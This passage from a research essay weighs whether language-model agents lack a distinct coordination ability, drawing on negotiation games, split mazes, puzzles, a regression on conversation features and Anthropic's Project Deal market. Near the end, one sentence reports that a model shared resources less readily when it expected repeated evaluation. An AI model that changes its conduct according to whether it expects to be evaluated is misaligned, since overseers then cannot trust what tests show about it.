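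The Stanford study's argument is weakest on conflicting interests, because an agent that sees both lists still has as much reason to hold out for a larger share. But at a ratio of 0.5 with a constant partner, revealing the lists cut overdraws from 11.2% to 3.8% of rounds and raised efficiency from 78.1% to 89.0%. Revealing them didn't change the agents' interests, so that part of the loss came from missing information rather than conflict.

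The fully compatible scenarios are better evidence, because even there, pairs that could see both lists missed the optimum in more than a third of rounds. But that result comes from only about 160 rounds, and the pairs lost just 9% of the possible reward.

In the mazes and puzzles, both agents have the same goal, so there is no conflict between them, but most pairs still do worse than a lone model. In Wang and colleagues' job-allocation task, however, groups whose members all had the facts did better than a lone model. A leader made the final decision, so the members did not have to choose separately. None of these studies combines the four conditions the argument requires: a shared reward, complete information, separate decisions and repeated solo runs.

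Even a sound argument by elimination would not show that the remaining failures come from one missing ability. Swapped coordinates, hasty agreement and broken commitments could all contribute, and they may have little in common.

### What "separate" could mean

Calling coordination a separate ability could mean that solo skill does little to predict how well a model coordinates. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between models' scores in their ten-agent game and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But with eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the true relationship could be strong. In addition, the ratings measure how much people like a model's answers, not its solo skill at the game.

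This kind of evidence is hard to get. To establish a good solo baseline, researchers choose tasks that almost every model can solve alone, which leaves little variation in solo scores to correlate with pair scores. In the Stanford game, all three models have a perfect record on the solo filter, but their optimum rates in self-play at a ratio of 1.0 range from 44% to 87%. An easy solo test evidently can't predict these differences, but a harder one might. Researchers could rank the models by their solo scores on larger allocation problems and check whether the ranking predicts how well pairs do on small ones.

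A strong correlation between finding the best allocation alone and coordinating in a pair would not prove that they are the same ability. Pupils who read well tend to be good at arithmetic, but they still have to learn arithmetic separately.

That example suggests coordination could also be separate in the sense that it improves in response to different things than solo problem-solving does. Some remedies only make sense with a partner, such as agreeing on which coordinate comes first or asking for a missing clue. But the instruction that mattered most in Sun and colleagues' puzzles was to recompute the answer before accepting it, and a lone model can do that too. Sonnet gained from reviewing its solo answers, which they describe as the same mechanism applied by one agent to its own work, though the review made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-4o mini. At least in some models, part of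 what looks like skill at coordination may therefore be a general habit of checking.

Coordination could also be separate in that it depends on a different process inside the model. Sun and colleagues' middle condition, in which a lone agent has to merge two partial views, provides indirect evidence on this. For each of the 11 models, adding a second agent reduced performance three to ten times as much as this merging did. Sun and colleagues conclude that merging two views is easy for an agent reasoning alone but hard for two agents working together.

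This locates most of the loss in the conversation, but test scores cannot show whether models use a different mechanism when they converse. A paired agent still has to keep track of facts, interpret ambiguous statements and decide when it has finished. It may be using the same abilities as a lone model under less favourable conditions. Experiments on models' internal activity, like those proposed for broken commitments, would give more direct evidence.

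### Whether stronger models coordinate better

If the gap between solo and paired performance disappears as models improve at everything else, there is less reason to treat coordination as a separate ability. On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 lost much less performance in pairs than most models did.

But the tax can shrink while coordination becomes a larger share of the remaining problem. GPT-5 falls 0.006 short of a perfect average on the puzzles alone and 0.068 short in pairs, about eleven times as much. Sonnet 4.5 falls 0.055 short alone and 0.131 short in pairs, a ratio of a little over two. GPT-5 has the smaller tax of the two, but its remaining errors occur almost entirely in pairs.

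Stronger models also sometimes do worse. In the mazes, both Grok 3 and Kimi K2 did worse than Grok 3 mini. In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 mixed up rows and columns, much as two copies of Sonnet did on the street map. Grok 3 mini often challenged wrong moves. When a Gemini partner mistakenly rejected one of its proposals, Grok 3 mini restated what each agent could see on the map and asked for agreement, and the partner corrected itself.

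In Yadav and colleagues' game, o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini, and more reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse at Cat and Dog. Both failures seem to come from wrong assumptions about the situation. Being better at solving problems does not necessarily correct such assumptions, and may help a model justify them.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on long tasks in a simulated world. It concludes that coordination is a distinct bottleneck, and that models competent at the basic tasks do not necessarily make progress as a team. Teams of different models coordinated worse than teams of copies of one model, the reverse of the efficiency results in the Stanford game. However, this comparison covers only six teams. The benchmark used a single environment and did not include any Claude models.

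### Predicting the size of the gap

Sun and colleagues also tried to predict how much of its solo score a model would lose on a given puzzle. They had about 350 combinations of model and puzzle. For each one, they measured features of the pairs' conversations, such as their length, how often the agents expressed agreement or disagreement, how much of their private views they disclosed and how often they mentioned coordinates. Their prediction has the form

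$$\hat g_{mt} = \beta_0 + \alpha_m + \gamma_{c(t)} + \sum_k \beta_k x_{kmt},$$

where $\hat g_{mt}$ is the predicted share of the solo score that model $m$ loses on puzzle $t$. The term $\alpha_m$ is a fixed amount for each model, $\gamma_{c(t)}$ is a fixed amount for the puzzle's family, and each $x_{kmt}$ is one feature of the conversations. They estimated the coefficients by ridge regression, which fits the data while penalising large coefficients so that the result depends less on chance patterns.

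The researchers tested the equation by repeatedly fitting it to some of the puzzles and predicting the losses on the rest. The predictions accounted for 47.5% of the variation, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.76. An equation fitted to pairs of copies also accounted for 41% of the variation among mixed pairs. When the researchers left out a whole model instead, the equation still ranked the losses in roughly the right order but got their overall level wrong.

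They conclude that some models lose more than others on every kind of puzzle because of differences in capability, and that features of the conversation help predict where each model loses most.

Part of this result follows from the form of the equation. It gives every model the same coefficients $\beta_k$, so it assumes a common slope. It can't predict the overall level of a model left out of the fit, because estimating $\alpha_m$ requires data from that model. Nor is $\alpha_m$ a direct measure of capability. The weakest models do have the largest values, but the term would also include the effects of differences in training or conversational style.

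The features come from finished conversations, so they may be consequences of failure. Two agents may talk longer because they are confused, and then making them talk less would not help. The regression therefore shows that the losses follow a pattern, but not whether the pattern reflects a separate ability. Replacing $\alpha_m$ with each model's score on difficult solo problems would make the regression more informative. If the predictions stayed as accurate, general ability would explain the differences between models. If they became much worse, something specific to working with a partner would be a better explanation.

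### Missing ability or unused ability

Prompts, software and default habits might produce the gap even if the models can coordinate. On this view, researchers are measuring what an agent does when nobody has told it how to work with a partner. Sun and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that a few lines of instructions could not have recovered 38% of the tax if the models lacked the ability.

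Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, found an extreme case of this sensitivity. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for notes, without telling them it was shared. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation. When the prompt included the words "check your workspace again before submitting", agents running on GPT-6 Astra read one another's notes in all 50 runs. Without those words, they did so in one. The same thing happened in a version of the experiment that another researcher built independently. These agents weren't negotiating, but researchers who tried only the shorter prompt would have concluded that the agents could not use each other's results.

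Test software can also hide an ability. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested nine language models in their simulated freight market, and DeepSeek-R1 70B closed deals in only 2.5% of negotiations. Its replies took about 92 seconds on the researchers' computer, over the 90-second limit, so the low rate may reflect slow replies rather than an inability to negotiate.

The improvement from a short prompt is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues suppose. A short prompt telling Sonnet to review its answer also improved its solo score, which doesn't show that solving puzzles requires no ability. They also argue that their four instructions do not work by making agents talk more, since the average conversation fell from 18.2 turns to 15.9. But the text per conversation rose by 43%, so some of the improvement may come from extra written reasoning. More than 60% of the tax remained even with the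 instructions.

If a prompt gives agents the solution, their success afterwards is no evidence that they could have found it themselves. For example, telling philosophers in odd and even seats to reach for different forks solves the problem for them. A reminder to think about what the others will do leaves the agents to find the solution, and with that reminder Gemini's deadlocks almost disappeared. This supports the idea that Gemini had an unused ability to coordinate in that game. A similar reminder did not help Qwen or Sonnet in the Stanford game.

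People who work well together usually notice without a reminder when they need to ask a question or confirm a number. If knowing when to do this is part of coordination, a model that does it only when told to has just part of the ability. Reminders that work on many unfamiliar tasks without hinting at the answer would be the best evidence that the missing part is small.

### From puzzles to agents that act for people

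Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the gap is wider in real work than in mazes, because real work is more complicated. It could also be narrower, since workplaces have shared documents, standard formats and tests that exist partly to prevent misunderstandings. The coding pairs in *CooperBench* had some of these aids and still lost nearly half of their solo successes, so the gap also occurs outside puzzles. Sun and colleagues expect their four steps to matter in such work too, though not with the same relative importance everywhere. For example, an agent should ask what its partner's function returns instead of guessing from the function's name.

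In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents also bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals were carried out.

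Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people for comparison. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus on average earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

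As in other haggling over prices, these differences don't measure coordination. The number of deals is more relevant, since a trade normally benefits both sides. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, but some of those may have come at the expense of Haiku users who wanted the same items. Anthropic's account doesn't give the best possible set of trades. Researchers could estimate it from the interviews, which recorded asking prices and what people were willing to pay, and compare the four markets with it.

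One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The two agents in the trade coordinated well, but the trade was of doubtful value. Puzzles exclude this kind of failure because each agent is given the exact value of every outcome.

User satisfaction would be a poor way to detect a gap in such markets. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, although Haiku's users got worse prices.

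The field evidence on prompts is mixed. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers given those instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a study of a large competition between agents prompted by the entrants, found that warmth was important for success and that dominance helped agents claim more value within a deal. Neither result shows how to reach a joint optimum.

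The freight tournament compared nine language models with conventional negotiating programs. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none, although Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any participant in the shipper's role. All nine were older open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and each ran with a single prompt. The market was synthetic, and the researchers work for a freight technology company. The scores measure each agent's own profit, so a model could lose every comparison and still be good at finding deals that benefit both sides.

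### The newest models

Tests of models from the second half of 2026 cover only parts of the problem. Paliskara and colleagues found that teams of Claude Opus 5 agents did worse than a single Opus 5 coordinator in every environment, but their teams were usually much larger than a pair. Hayler and colleagues tested Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in Cat and Dog, where the agents cannot talk.

*CLASHarness* (2026) tests how agents handle conflicts with other agents while using a computer. GPT-6 Astra scores highest, at 28.7, followed by Opus 5 at 25.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 12.0. Newer models generally do better, but using a computer is hard even without other agents, so we would need a solo baseline to tell how much of the shortfall comes from them.

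*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) measures willingness to cooperate in GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up resources more readily for a counterpart that seemed similar to itself, and much less readily when it expected repeated evaluation. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra on games, but such ratings compare models with one another and do not measure how close a pair comes to its joint optimum.

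As of early December 2026, no published results appear to exist for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 or the GPT-6 models on the Stanford game, the split mazes or the 32 puzzles. Since GPT-5 had almost closed the gap on mazes in 2025, these models may solve such small problems easily even in pairs. The results for Opus 5 make it less likely that larger teams working for several people will also do well.
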